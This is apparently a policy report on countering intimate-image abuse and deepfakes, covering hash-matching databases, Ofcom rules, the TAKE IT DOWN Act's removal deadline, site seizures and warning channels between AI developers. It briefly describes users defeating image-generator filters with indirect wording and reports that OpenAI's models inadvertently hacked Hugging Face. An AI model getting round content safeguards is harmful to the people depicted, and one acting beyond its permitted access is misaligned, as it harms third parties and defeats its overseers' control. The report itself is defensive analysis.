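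Sharing sexual images of children is illegal regardless of consent, so a company can remove a match with more confidence than it could for an image of an adult. But a company may choose not to use the lists. Coffren (2025), testifying for NCMEC before a US Senate committee, pointed out that the federal reporting requirement doesn't oblige platforms to look for child sexual exploitation or remove material after someone reports it.

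Counts of reports can be misleading. NCMEC's *The work never stops* lists 21.3 million CyberTipline reports in 2025, of which more than 1.5 million had some connection to generative AI. Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of those, and none contained information that anyone could act on. The remaining 400,000 or so included more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in AI training data. The 1.5 million figure therefore reflects one company's reporting more than the amount of new AI-generated abuse.

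AI companies have made broader commitments on child abuse than on intimate images of adults. The *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025), from the child safety non-profit Thorn, covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Stability AI and several others. All had agreed to report regularly on how they were carrying out a set of principles. These include fighting both real and AI-generated abuse material on their services.

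### Lantern's account signals

Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets companies share information about child sexual exploitation besides hashes. The Tech Coalition is an industry body with about 60 members, and its new members include NVIDIA and Stability AI, according to its *Annual transparency report 2025*.

A platform that bans a user for trading abuse images can share information about the account, such as a username, through Lantern. Another company can then check whether the same person is active on its service, and might find abuse that hash matching would have missed.

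Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* gives the number of signals, or pieces of information, that companies shared that year:

| Type of signal | Number shared in 2025 | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 38% |
| Keywords and generative AI prompts | 32,729 | 3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 1% |

Account information was the smallest category, but a single account can lead to many files, so these numbers don't show which type was most useful. The prompts are the most relevant to model providers. If one provider finds wording that gets abusive images past its filters, others can test the same wording on their own systems before anyone uses it there to generate an image.

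Thirty-one companies had enrolled, including three financial institutions. Eight, among them Adobe, Cloudflare and OnlyFans, were not yet contributing regularly. Signals led to action against 31,504 accounts, 17,778 pieces of content and 27,646 web addresses during the year. These are better measures than the number of signals because they count only cases where a company checked the information and acted on it.

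Action against accounts doesn't seem to have grown as fast as signal sharing. Going by the totals in Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025*, companies have shared more than two million signals since 2023, nearly half of them in 2025. They acted on 164,575 accounts over the same period, but only about a fifth of those in 2025. Perhaps newer signals were less useful, companies had already banned the most obvious offenders, or some companies reported their actions differently.

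No similar programme seems to exist for intimate images of adults, although one could be useful. If X had shared details of the people whose repeated requests led to much of the abuse on Grok, other companies could have watched for them.

But sharing information about people is riskier than sharing information about files. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that companies might act on unsubstantiated signals and wrongly shut someone out of several services at once. Signals also lose context as they pass between companies. Participants therefore agree not to accept contributions directly from governments, and must disclose any government request for access within 14 days. BSR also recommended quality checks on signals and suggested that the Tech Coalition explore outside audits and access for trusted researchers.

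### Wrong entries in a list nobody can inspect

StopNCII's main promise to victims is that nobody will see their pictures, so it can't check that a hash represents an intimate image, or that the person who submitted it is the one shown. A user might select the wrong file. Someone could also submit a performer's commercial videos to damage her business, or a lawful news photograph to make it harder to share. StopNCII's rules exclude commercial images, but it relies on users to follow them.

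The main safeguard is that companies are supposed to review a matching image before removing it. This should protect the news photograph, because a reviewer can see that it is not intimate. It works less well for the performer, because a reviewer can't tell from the picture whether she agreed to its publication. She would probably need to appeal and show that she had agreed.

As with GIFCT's database, outside researchers can't audit the entries by looking at the hashes, but they could learn a lot from the share of matches that a service's reviewers reject. A 1% rejection rate would mean wrong entries are a small problem on that service, while a 20% rate would make automatic removal hard to justify. The rate would miss mistakes about consent, so successful appeals should be counted too.

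### Ofcom's hash-matching rules

Britain has moved beyond voluntary hash matching. Ofcom consulted on hash matching for intimate images in June 2025. In February 2026, a month after opening its investigation into Grok's pictures on X, it said it would fast-track its decision. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) confirmed the measures on 18 May, and they took effect on 30 September.

The main measure applies to services on which people can share pictures or videos. According to Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), it covers:

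- large services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse;
- high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK;
- high-risk pornography and file-sharing services of any size.

Digital Watch's *UK proposes hash-matching rules to combat intimate image abuse in search results* describes a similar measure for large general search services. The measure puts pressure on Google to finish what it started testing in 2025.

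Companies can choose another method, but Ofcom warned them in September that they must prove it is equally effective. Ofcom recommends StopNCII but doesn't require it, though it wants companies to use a database at least as good.

The rules treat hashes differently depending on whether anyone has checked the image. A hash is "verified" if someone determined that the image was intimate image abuse before its hash entered the database. Hashes that victims submit to StopNCII are unverified, because nobody else has seen the pictures. The first time an image matches an unverified hash, the company should review the image. After that, the company may remove further matches automatically if it is confident enough in the system. Reviewers then have at least one chance to catch a wrong entry without looking at every copy.

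Under the rule, a company that finds a wrong entry should take reasonable steps to have the hash removed from the database. But a perceptual hash may flag a harmless photograph that merely resembles an intimate one. The entry is still correct in that case, and deleting it would leave the victim unprotected. The company should therefore treat the entry as wrong only if it believes the photograph's hash matches it exactly, or has another good reason to think it is wrong.

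Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) advises more human review when a company uses unverified hashes or sets its system to catch more altered copies. A company can review less when it is confident in its results and review would delay removal. Companies should look at abusive images that the system missed. At least every six months, they should check whether the balance between wrong matches and missed ones is right, and they must keep a written record of their decisions. The measure doesn't require them to publish that record, so outsiders may not learn how often the lists are wrong.

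Under another provision, a company that learns of an intimate image missing from its databases should take reasonable steps to add the hash. This could eventually help victims more than the matching itself. If the company uses StopNCII's shared database, a report to one platform could protect the victim on all the others that use it, even if she has never heard of StopNCII.

The measure has some of the same gaps as StopNCII. Companies may use exact hashes for video if their database doesn't support perceptual ones, which allows StopNCII's use of MD5. The measure also applies only to publicly shared content, but Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) names instant messaging, along with adult services, as a sector at particularly high risk. Under this measure, Ofcom may be able to act on pictures in a messaging app's public channels, but it can't act on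 those in private chats.

By 26 October, less than four weeks after the measures took effect, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it declined to name. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, a change that years of voluntary recruitment had not achieved. Several others had blocked visitors from the UK. Fewer people in Britain then see the images, but the images stay online for everyone else, and a British victim may no longer be able to check whether hers are among them.

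Ofcom also tightened its rules on child sexual abuse images in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (16 November 2026). According to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, the new rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services.

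## Legal removal deadlines and what delay costs

Britain's hash-matching rules require platforms to look for intimate images they can already recognise. Under the main American law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), platforms have to act only after the person in the image complains, and then have 48 hours to remove it. The Act also made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), but platforms had a year to prepare, so their removal duty began on 19 May 2026.

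A 48-hour removal deadline is demanding for a company that used to ignore reports. How much harm the deadline prevents depends on how fast people see an image and how long it is online before anyone requests its removal.

### What the 48-hour rule requires

The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, must send the platform a written request containing:

- a physical or electronic signature;
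- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is there without their consent, with any relevant details;
- contact information.

The platform must remove the image "as soon as possible", and no later than 48 hours after it receives a valid request. A request that lacks a signature probably isn't valid and so doesn't start the 48 hours. The deadline is the same however long the image has been online.

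The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly carry content from users, including messages and games. It also covers any site that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images, whoever supplies them. Email and broadband providers are exempt. A chatbot that returns pictures only to the user who asked for them is probably outside the definition too, because it doesn't mainly carry content from users.

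The rule on copies is harder to interpret. Within the same 48 hours, a platform must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. Its guidance for businesses is more demanding, telling platforms that they must find and remove duplicates even if victims don't report each one. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick, also describes the duty as covering "duplicates".

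A platform could argue that a copy is "known" only if someone has already pointed it out, and "identical" only if the files match exactly. Exact hashes would then be enough, and the platform could leave up every copy that another app had recompressed. The FTC's reading helps victims more, but a court might not accept that a resized copy is identical. The FTC also recommends, but does not require, that platforms use hashes to stop removed images from returning and share those hashes with StopNCII or NCMEC's service.

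The removal duty covers AI-generated images, according to the FTC. But the Act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one, so it is arguable whether crude or openly labelled fakes qualify. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) mentions a trend on X of slightly altering pictures of famous women to give them more revealing clothes or different bodies without undressing them completely. Many of these pictures probably fall outside the removal duty because they aren't quite intimate.

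A platform that breaks the rule may have to pay up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, 1,000 ignored requests could cost about $53 million. The FTC can also act against non-profit organisations, which are normally outside much of its authority. The removal part of the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that misses the deadline, so they depend on the FTC to take up their complaints.

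### The first months

The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website on the day the duty began. The week before, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline.

For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reporters checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some of these options were hard to find. Bluesky placed its option under "Adult content" and seemed to offer nothing to people without an account, although the FTC advises platforms to let anyone file a request. Advertisements for paid removal services could also push the official reporting pages down the search results.

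The check covered only whether the forms existed. A missing form is the easiest violation for a regulator to prove, because staff can check for the form themselves without waiting for a victim to come forward. On 20 May, the FTC started with this violation, warning 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools about their obligations. In its template for the letters, the FTC (2026) told recipients that staff had found potential violations, including the lack of any removal process, and asked for a reply within 48 hours.

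Proving that a platform missed the deadline requires evidence of what the victim sent, when it arrived, and when the image disappeared. The FTC therefore wants platforms to give each request a tracking number and tell people the outcome. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, advises people who are still waiting after 48 hours. Comparing the number of complaints about missed deadlines with the number of requests platforms received would be a reasonable first measure of compliance.

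Even a victim who gets a reply may not know whether the image has been removed. The Applied Social Media Lab (2026), a Harvard group, criticises platforms that respond to a report by hiding the image only from the person who reported it. That shouldn't count as removal under the Act, but the victim would have to log out or ask a friend to look before she knew she had grounds to complain.

### Why 48 hours is late for a viral post

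The half-life of a post is the time it takes to get half of its lifetime views. If hourly views fall by the same percentage every hour, half of the remaining views arrive during each half-life. The share of lifetime views still to come after *t* hours is then 2^(−t/h), where *h* is the half-life in hours.

The table applies this formula to two half-lives given earlier and one invented for comparison. Each figure is the most that a removal at that time could prevent.

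| What is fading | Half-life | Left after 3 hours | Left after 17 hours | Left after 48 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views of the median tweet | 80 minutes | 21% | Less than 0.1% | Almost none |
| Reposts on X, on average | 6.25 hours | 72% | 15% | 0.5% |
| Views of a video that people keep finding through search (invented) | 1 week | 99% | 93% | 82% |

Views of real posts don't decline this smoothly, and a viral post may spread again when a large account shares it. But the first two rows show why a platform can meet a 48-hour limit and still prevent almost none of the views. X took about 17 hours to remove the most-viewed Taylor Swift deepfake in 2024. Even if someone had filed a valid request the minute it appeared, X would have met today's deadline with about 31 hours to spare.

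The rule helps most in the case in the third row. An intimate image on a searchable page can draw a few viewers a week for years, and they may include the victim's colleagues or a future employer. Removing the image after 48 hours prevents most of those views. The deadline therefore works much better for old images that keep resurfacing than for a fast-moving incident.

### How long illegal posts stay up

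Takedowns usually take much longer than 48 hours. EU law requires large platforms to record each moderation decision in a public database, including the dates the content was posted and removed. Truong and colleagues collected the 2024 records in which five platforms said they acted because the content was illegal. They excluded the platform X because its data looked suspicious.

They then fitted a simple curve to each platform's delays:

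P(t) = exp(−t/τ)

Here P(t) is the share of items still online *t* days after publication, and τ is the mean delay in days. The curve assumes that every item still online has the same chance of removal each day, however old it is. For TikTok, τ is 6 days, so about 15% of the remaining items come down each day. After 48 hours, the share still online is exp(−2/6), or 72%. The last column below repeats this calculation for each platform.

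| Platform | Records | Mean delay (τ) | Still up 48 hours after publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 72% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 94% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 98% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 99% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 99% |

The mean delay would have to be about 16 hours for 95% of items to be removed within 48 hours of publication. TikTok, the fastest of the five platforms, had a mean delay nine times as long, at 6 days. The mean was also 6 days for its 12,271 removals of non-consensual intimate images.

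The ranking is less reliable than it looks because the platforms were removing different kinds of content. About 92% of YouTube's records concern copyright, where an owner may discover a video long after it was uploaded. For hate speech, the mean delay was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. YouTube was still far slower on child endangerment, averaging 88 days compared with 1 day on TikTok. Its mean delay for privacy violations was 2,362 days, probably because people complained about videos that had been online for years.

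The records are also a small and unusual selection, because platforms classify more than 99% of their moderation decisions as breaches of their own rules and never declare the content illegal. Obvious cases that software removes within minutes may mostly be in that larger group, which would make the platforms look slower here than they are overall. Other errors make the platforms look faster, because the fitted curves understate the number of very long delays and content that nobody removed has no record.

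### What faster removal would achieve

To estimate the effect of these delays, Truong and colleagues simulated a social network of 10,006 accounts, with about 1.8 million follower links taken from real Twitter data. At each step, an account could post something new, reshare something from its feed or do nothing. About 1% of new messages were illegal, and the program removed each of these at random, at a rate set by τ. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times without removal and 70 times for each delay, then compared how much illegal content people saw.

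| Mean delay | Effect compared with no removal |
| --- | --- |
| Under about 9 hours | Illegal content in feeds, views of it and the number of people who saw it all fell by 95–100% |
| 1 day | Views and the number of people reached fell by only about 60% |
| More than 46 days | Almost no reduction in illegal content in feeds |

By this estimate, removal on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube came too late to make any practical difference to spread, while on Facebook and TikTok it still did some good. Cutting the delay from a month to a week would help much less than cutting it from a day to a few hours.

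Nine hours should not become a target, though. The median tweet has had most of its views by then, so removing it can't prevent 95% of them. The simulation's result is probably more optimistic because its messages can circulate for weeks if nobody removes them, which leaves many later views to prevent. The simulation may fit content that people keep resharing better than it fits a typical post.

Removal is also more complete in the simulation than in reality. When the program deletes a message, it disappears from every feed at once, but real users save images and upload them again, often elsewhere. The simulated accounts see only posts from accounts they follow, so a harmful image might reach a large audience sooner on a service that recommends posts from strangers. Truong and colleagues also had to assume that illegal content is as appealing as any other. If it is more appealing, they may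 have underestimated the harm from delay.

Truong and colleagues cite earlier studies, including Schneider and Rizoiu's *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (2023), as also showing that delay makes moderation less effective. Most of those studies concerned misinformation, often during emergencies when platforms had adopted exceptional measures.

### The delay before anyone complains

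A legal deadline that starts with a notice can't shorten the time before the notice, when most of the delay seems to occur. According to Truong and colleagues, most platforms reported a median time of under 24 hours from notice to action in 2024. The median delay from publication to action, estimated from fitted curves, ranged from about 4 days on TikTok to 198 on YouTube. The two sets of figures cover different content, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. But unless the platforms' own reports are badly wrong, the gap is large enough that much of the delay must have come before anyone reported the content or the platform detected it.

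Suppose a fake nude of the councillor appears at 9:00 on Monday. A friend tells her about it on Thursday morning, and she files a valid request at 9:00. The platform removes the picture at 9:00 on Saturday, exactly at the 48-hour deadline, after it has been online for five days. With a two-hour deadline, it would still have been online for three days and two hours.

Shortening the first three days takes different measures. Platforms can match uploads against known hashes and prioritise reports from organisations with a record of accuracy, which EU law calls trusted flaggers. Neither helps much with a new fake that only a few people have seen. Truong and colleagues also want the EU database to record when a platform first learned of each item. That would show how much of the delay a deadline could remove, and it seems a modest request, since platforms already record the other two dates.

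### Two ways to report the same kind of image

Legal pressure can still change how a platform responds to a notice. The clearest evidence is *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), an experiment on X from before the Act. Researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images and reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement.

| Type of report | Images reported | Images removed | Time |
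| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright infringement | 25 | 25 | Within 25 hours |
| Non-consensual nudity | 25 | 0 | Still online after more than three weeks |

Chance can't explain a difference of 25 to 0. Even allowing for the small sample, X was probably removing fewer than about one in nine of the images reported for nudity. In a University of Michigan news report, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, Hindi (2026) presents the result as evidence that legal pressure matters. Legal pressure is the most likely explanation, because a US platform that ignores valid copyright notices can become liable for the infringement, while in 2024 X faced no comparable federal penalty for ignoring nudity reports.

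The experiment can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of how X handles copyright notices. X may have had more staff on copyright, simpler instructions for them, or software that accepted a properly completed notice without much review. Removing all 25 images also doesn't show that X judged the copyright claims carefully, since a platform that removed everything on request would have done the same.

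Copyright is also a poor substitute for a privacy rule. It normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a woman whose former partner took the picture can't honestly claim it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act instead lets her file a notice based on her lack of consent. Repeating the experiment under the Act would be a good test of whether X now treats the two kinds of report alike, but researchers would again have to decide whether it is acceptable to post nude images.

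### Speed and mistaken removals

The features that make copyright notices effective also make them easy to abuse, and some of the new law's safeguards are weak. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and legal protection for platforms that remove content by mistake lead them to "shoot first, ask questions never." She worries about trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech that the government dislikes.

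The financial incentives support her concern. Suppose a moderator thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being genuine. If the FTC caught every wrongful refusal and sought the maximum penalty, refusing would have an expected cost of about $2,650. Removing the post costs the platform almost nothing, and the Act protects it from liability if it acted in good faith on apparent signs of unlawful publication, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

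The FTC can penalise only a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform that rejects an obviously false request should be safe, though a cautious company may remove the content anyway. The Act doesn't require platforms to tell the uploader about a request or offer an appeal, and it sets no specific penalty for making a false request.

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a legal critique, notes that the removal duty may also cover more content than the criminal offense. To convict someone of publishing an intimate image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the image isn't a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended or caused harm. A removal request requires neither, so someone could use one against a newsworthy picture that is legal to publish. Indicator quotes President Trump telling Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Pfefferkorn also expects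 uneven enforcement, with few consequences for companies close to the administration, particularly X.

Germany and Austria tried to balance speed and accuracy by giving platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced fixed limits like these with a duty to act "expeditiously", which gives moderators time for hard cases but makes it difficult to tell when a platform is late.

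France's Avia law would have given platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content, and one hour to remove terrorist or child sexual abuse material that the authorities reported. The Constitutional Council struck down both limits in June 2020. According to Truong and colleagues, the Council reasoned that it often isn't obvious whether content is unlawful, and that the deadlines left platforms no time to wait for a judge. Companies would have had to decide for themselves, under threat of punishment.

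That objection is weaker against the American law, which covers one kind of image rather than hateful speech in general. A moderator can usually see that a picture is intimate, and a fake of someone who says she never consented rarely raises a hard question about free expression. Consent is harder to judge, as it is for companies that review StopNCII matches, because a false request to remove a performer's own video can look exactly like a real one.

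Victims still have a strong case for putting speed first, because a platform can restore a wrongly removed picture but can't make strangers or colleagues forget an intimate one. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* argues that platforms should let victims report an image without opening an account or interacting with it again, and should also protect consensual content. A sensible way to do both would be to hide a reported image as soon as a complete request arrives, tell the uploader, and make the final decision within the 48 hours. The Act's protection for platforms covers disabling access in good faith as well as permanent removal. For uncertain cases generally, Truong and colleagues recommend the milder step of reducing a post's visibility while platforms assess it.

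Hiding reported content before reviewing it would still let a malicious user take someone's lawful work offline for two days, so platforms would need to restrict people who repeatedly file false requests.

### Sites that exist to host deepfakes

None of this works well against sites that exist to publish sexual deepfakes. The removal duty covers them, and the FTC can fine them, but their operators may be anonymous or abroad and have little reason to answer a request. CFake, a large site of this kind, told upset celebrities to contact its operators, then asked why they felt disadvantaged when almost every other famous woman was on the site too.

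In June 2026 the US government used federal warrants to seize the web addresses of CFake and a related site, SOCFake, and redirected visitors to a law enforcement notice. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that prosecutors called this the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Prosecutors relied on the criminal part of the law, which lets authorities take property used to commit the offence.

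Italian police had alerted the Americans and passed evidence to France. On 10 June, French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on suspicion of helping to run CFake. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, and 4 million views a month.

Those figures come to about 22 files per person, and each file might otherwise have needed its own request. Each file also appears to have averaged only 13 views a month. Unlike a viral post, these files had a small but steady audience, so even a late removal prevents a lot of viewing. The process was slow. US investigators interviewed one victim in February, more than three months before the seizure.

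Cole reports that in September of that year the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized a separate group of 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, mostly public figures. His office believes it was the largest seizure of such sites in history. That may be true by number of sites, but CFake alone showed more than ten times as many people. Bragg cited a 2023 state law and said his office could act "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan".

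Seizing a domain takes away the site's address but doesn't by itself delete its files. An operator who still has the files can reopen under another name, so the arrest in France matters at least as much as redirecting the address. The activity can also continue on other sites, as *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* found after MrDeepFakes closed. That study came out in February 2026, before either seizure, so it can't show whether seizing several sites at once and arresting an operator works better.

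Forums may be harder to replace than image collections because their users have to find one another again after a forum closes. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) treats forums as part of the system that sustains the making of these images. MrDeepFakes closed after an investigation by journalists at CBC, Der Spiegel and Bellingcat and after losing a service provider, a loss that Ding and colleagues describe. Withdrawing service from a site can be faster than a criminal case, but the operator gets no trial and a private company makes the decision.

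Criminal penalties may deter some people from making or posting the images. In September 2026, a court sentenced James Strahler, the first person convicted under the Act, to 15 years in prison. Investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices. His sentence is a poor guide to what a typical offender would face, because his crimes also included threats of violence, and the Act's own maximum is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three years for an image of a child.

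The seized sites mostly showed famous women, whose images were in public view and whose cases attract attention. Private victims are harder to protect this way. Indicator notes that many sexual deepfakes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages, where the person shown can't see or report them.

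## Warning channels between AI developers

When one image generator refuses a request, the user can try another within minutes. The 4chan users who made sexual pictures of Taylor Swift shared ways to get past several companies' filters, so the first company to notice could have told the others which wording worked. AI developers have a formal channel for warnings like this, but they built it for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. There is no public record of anyone using it during a viral deepfake.

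### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Leading AI developers launched the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. According to testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026), it had six members in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The definitions below come from the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, and the last column applies them to deepfakes.

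| Category | What it covers | Nearest equivalent in a deepfake incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get past safeguards) | Wording that gets nude pictures past a filter |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and who may be behind them | A group that organises to defeat filters |
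| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | Probably none |

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement's purpose as managing "key risks to national security and public safety". It names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with advanced cyberattacks. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models.

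*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) argues that keeping the scope of these warning channels narrow gets useful information to the teams who can fix the problem. That seems right, since staff would soon ignore a channel that carried every offensive picture.

It is hard to tell how well the channel works. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The May brief adds that the exchanges led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document reports how many warnings members sent, how long they took to arrive or what the recipients did. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the channel to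 share ways to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models. Such copying threatens the companies' business as well as public security, so they had an unusually strong reason to cooperate.

The brief also distinguishes continuous information sharing from incident response, which happens in real time and is mainly the job of the affected developer's own staff. The agreement lets members use shared information to prepare their response plans. But the Forum's public documents don't describe a joint procedure for use during an incident, such as GIFCT's activation procedure for attack videos.

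### Would a viral deepfake qualify?

A fake picture or video almost certainly wouldn't qualify under the Forum's agreement, because it is neither a flaw in a model nor a dangerous capability, but the method used to make it might. In the Swift case, people used indirect wording to get sexual pictures past the filters in Microsoft's Designer, which ran on an OpenAI model. Both companies belong to the Forum, and Microsoft could reasonably have called the wording a jailbreak. Another member could have replied that sexual pictures of a singer are not the kind of public safety risk the agreement was meant for. A fake evacuation notice in a war would more plausibly count as one.

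The Grok incident fits even less well. Most users just asked for what they wanted, so there was no jailbreak to report, and Grok's developer, xAI, isn't a member of the Forum. ElevenLabs, whose software cloned Biden's voice, isn't a member either. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other "frontier AI companies", but a firm that makes only voices or images might not count as one.

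Even a wider agreement would leave out many of the companies that need the warning. A developer that bans someone who has made 40 fake nudes of the councillor could send other developers the wording of the requests, so they can refuse similar ones, and send platforms the hashes of the pictures, so they can block uploads. The Forum's members include the owners of Facebook, YouTube and LinkedIn, but not TikTok, Reddit or X.

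Lantern already lets companies exchange hashes and AI prompts, but only to combat child sexual exploitation. No such channel exists for cases involving adults, though Lantern's existence suggests that one is technically feasible.

### Warnings that led to action

Developers also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and what they did about it. Companies outside the Forum can read these too. In August 2024, Microsoft published findings about an Iranian influence operation that it called Storm-2035. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts used to write articles and comments for the operation, and said Microsoft's information had helped its investigation.

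This is good evidence that one developer's warning can help another to act, and it required no special agreement. But a week is far too long to wait when an image is going viral, and companies usually publish threat reports after they have investigated. A report written during an incident would contain more mistakes and could reveal to the culprits what the company knows. The Forum has reduced the delay in some cases by arranging for researchers at other firms to be notified of OpenAI's threat reports and of several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. It doesn't disclose what those firms did with the information.

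Rival developers will also share unflattering findings when they have time to agree on terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the two companies tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated abuse.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After OpenAI disclosed the incident, other AI companies disclosed troubling incidents of their own (ABC News, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026). OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted them to check their systems, or made it less embarrassing to reveal incidents they already knew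 about.

### The cryptography statement

OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement on 5 December about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and withheld their methods. They also restricted access to the findings and strengthened safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks.

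It is encouraging that the two companies, which compete intensely, agreed on a single public message about something so sensitive. It isn't clear how much they told each other before going to the government, or whether they shared technical details. The statement is therefore stronger evidence of coordinated publicity than of one developer warning another.

The week before was less orderly. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a confusing series of announcements:

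- On Monday 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which outside cryptographers considered impractical. The joint statement later said this work was unrelated to the weaknesses the two companies had found.
- On Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies supported the call.
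- The same day, the agency and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
- By Saturday, cryptocurrency prices had plunged, and the government and the two companies issued coordinated statements to calm people.

Most of the differences between a deepfake incident and this case make coordination harder. The cryptographic weaknesses were secret, so the companies could spend weeks deciding what to reveal, whereas a viral video is already public and gaining views. Keeping the method secret also protected the public, but in a deepfake incident many companies need to know what to look for, including some that the sender may not trust.

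A deepfake warning can be much simpler. A platform can check a hash without understanding how the image was made, and a mistaken warning about a picture is unlikely to move financial markets. If companies had agreed on the format and contacts beforehand, they could send a warning without negotiating a joint statement.

### The Paris Call and the White House accord

At a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron, several AI companies promised to work on faster alerts. The Élysée's version of the text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is dated 9 November. In the version published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems".

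The detailed wording is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other signs of serious harm, including between AI companies, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadline for alerts and establishes no agreed contact point. A deepfake might count as a sign of serious harm, but the declaration doesn't mention deepfakes.

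The two published lists of signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom appear only on the Dutch list, and Sakana AI only on Stanciuc's. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and two companies whose products generate synthetic media, Black Forest Labs (images) and Synthesia (video presenters). Google, Meta, xAI, the United States and China are on neither. A warning system limited to the signatories would therefore exclude Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X, where the fakes in the earlier cases got most of their views.

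An American agreement includes some of the missing companies. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, signed a White House accord in September with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies later set dates for five commitments, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls and a board review are due by the end of January. None of the five commitments concerns alerts between companies.

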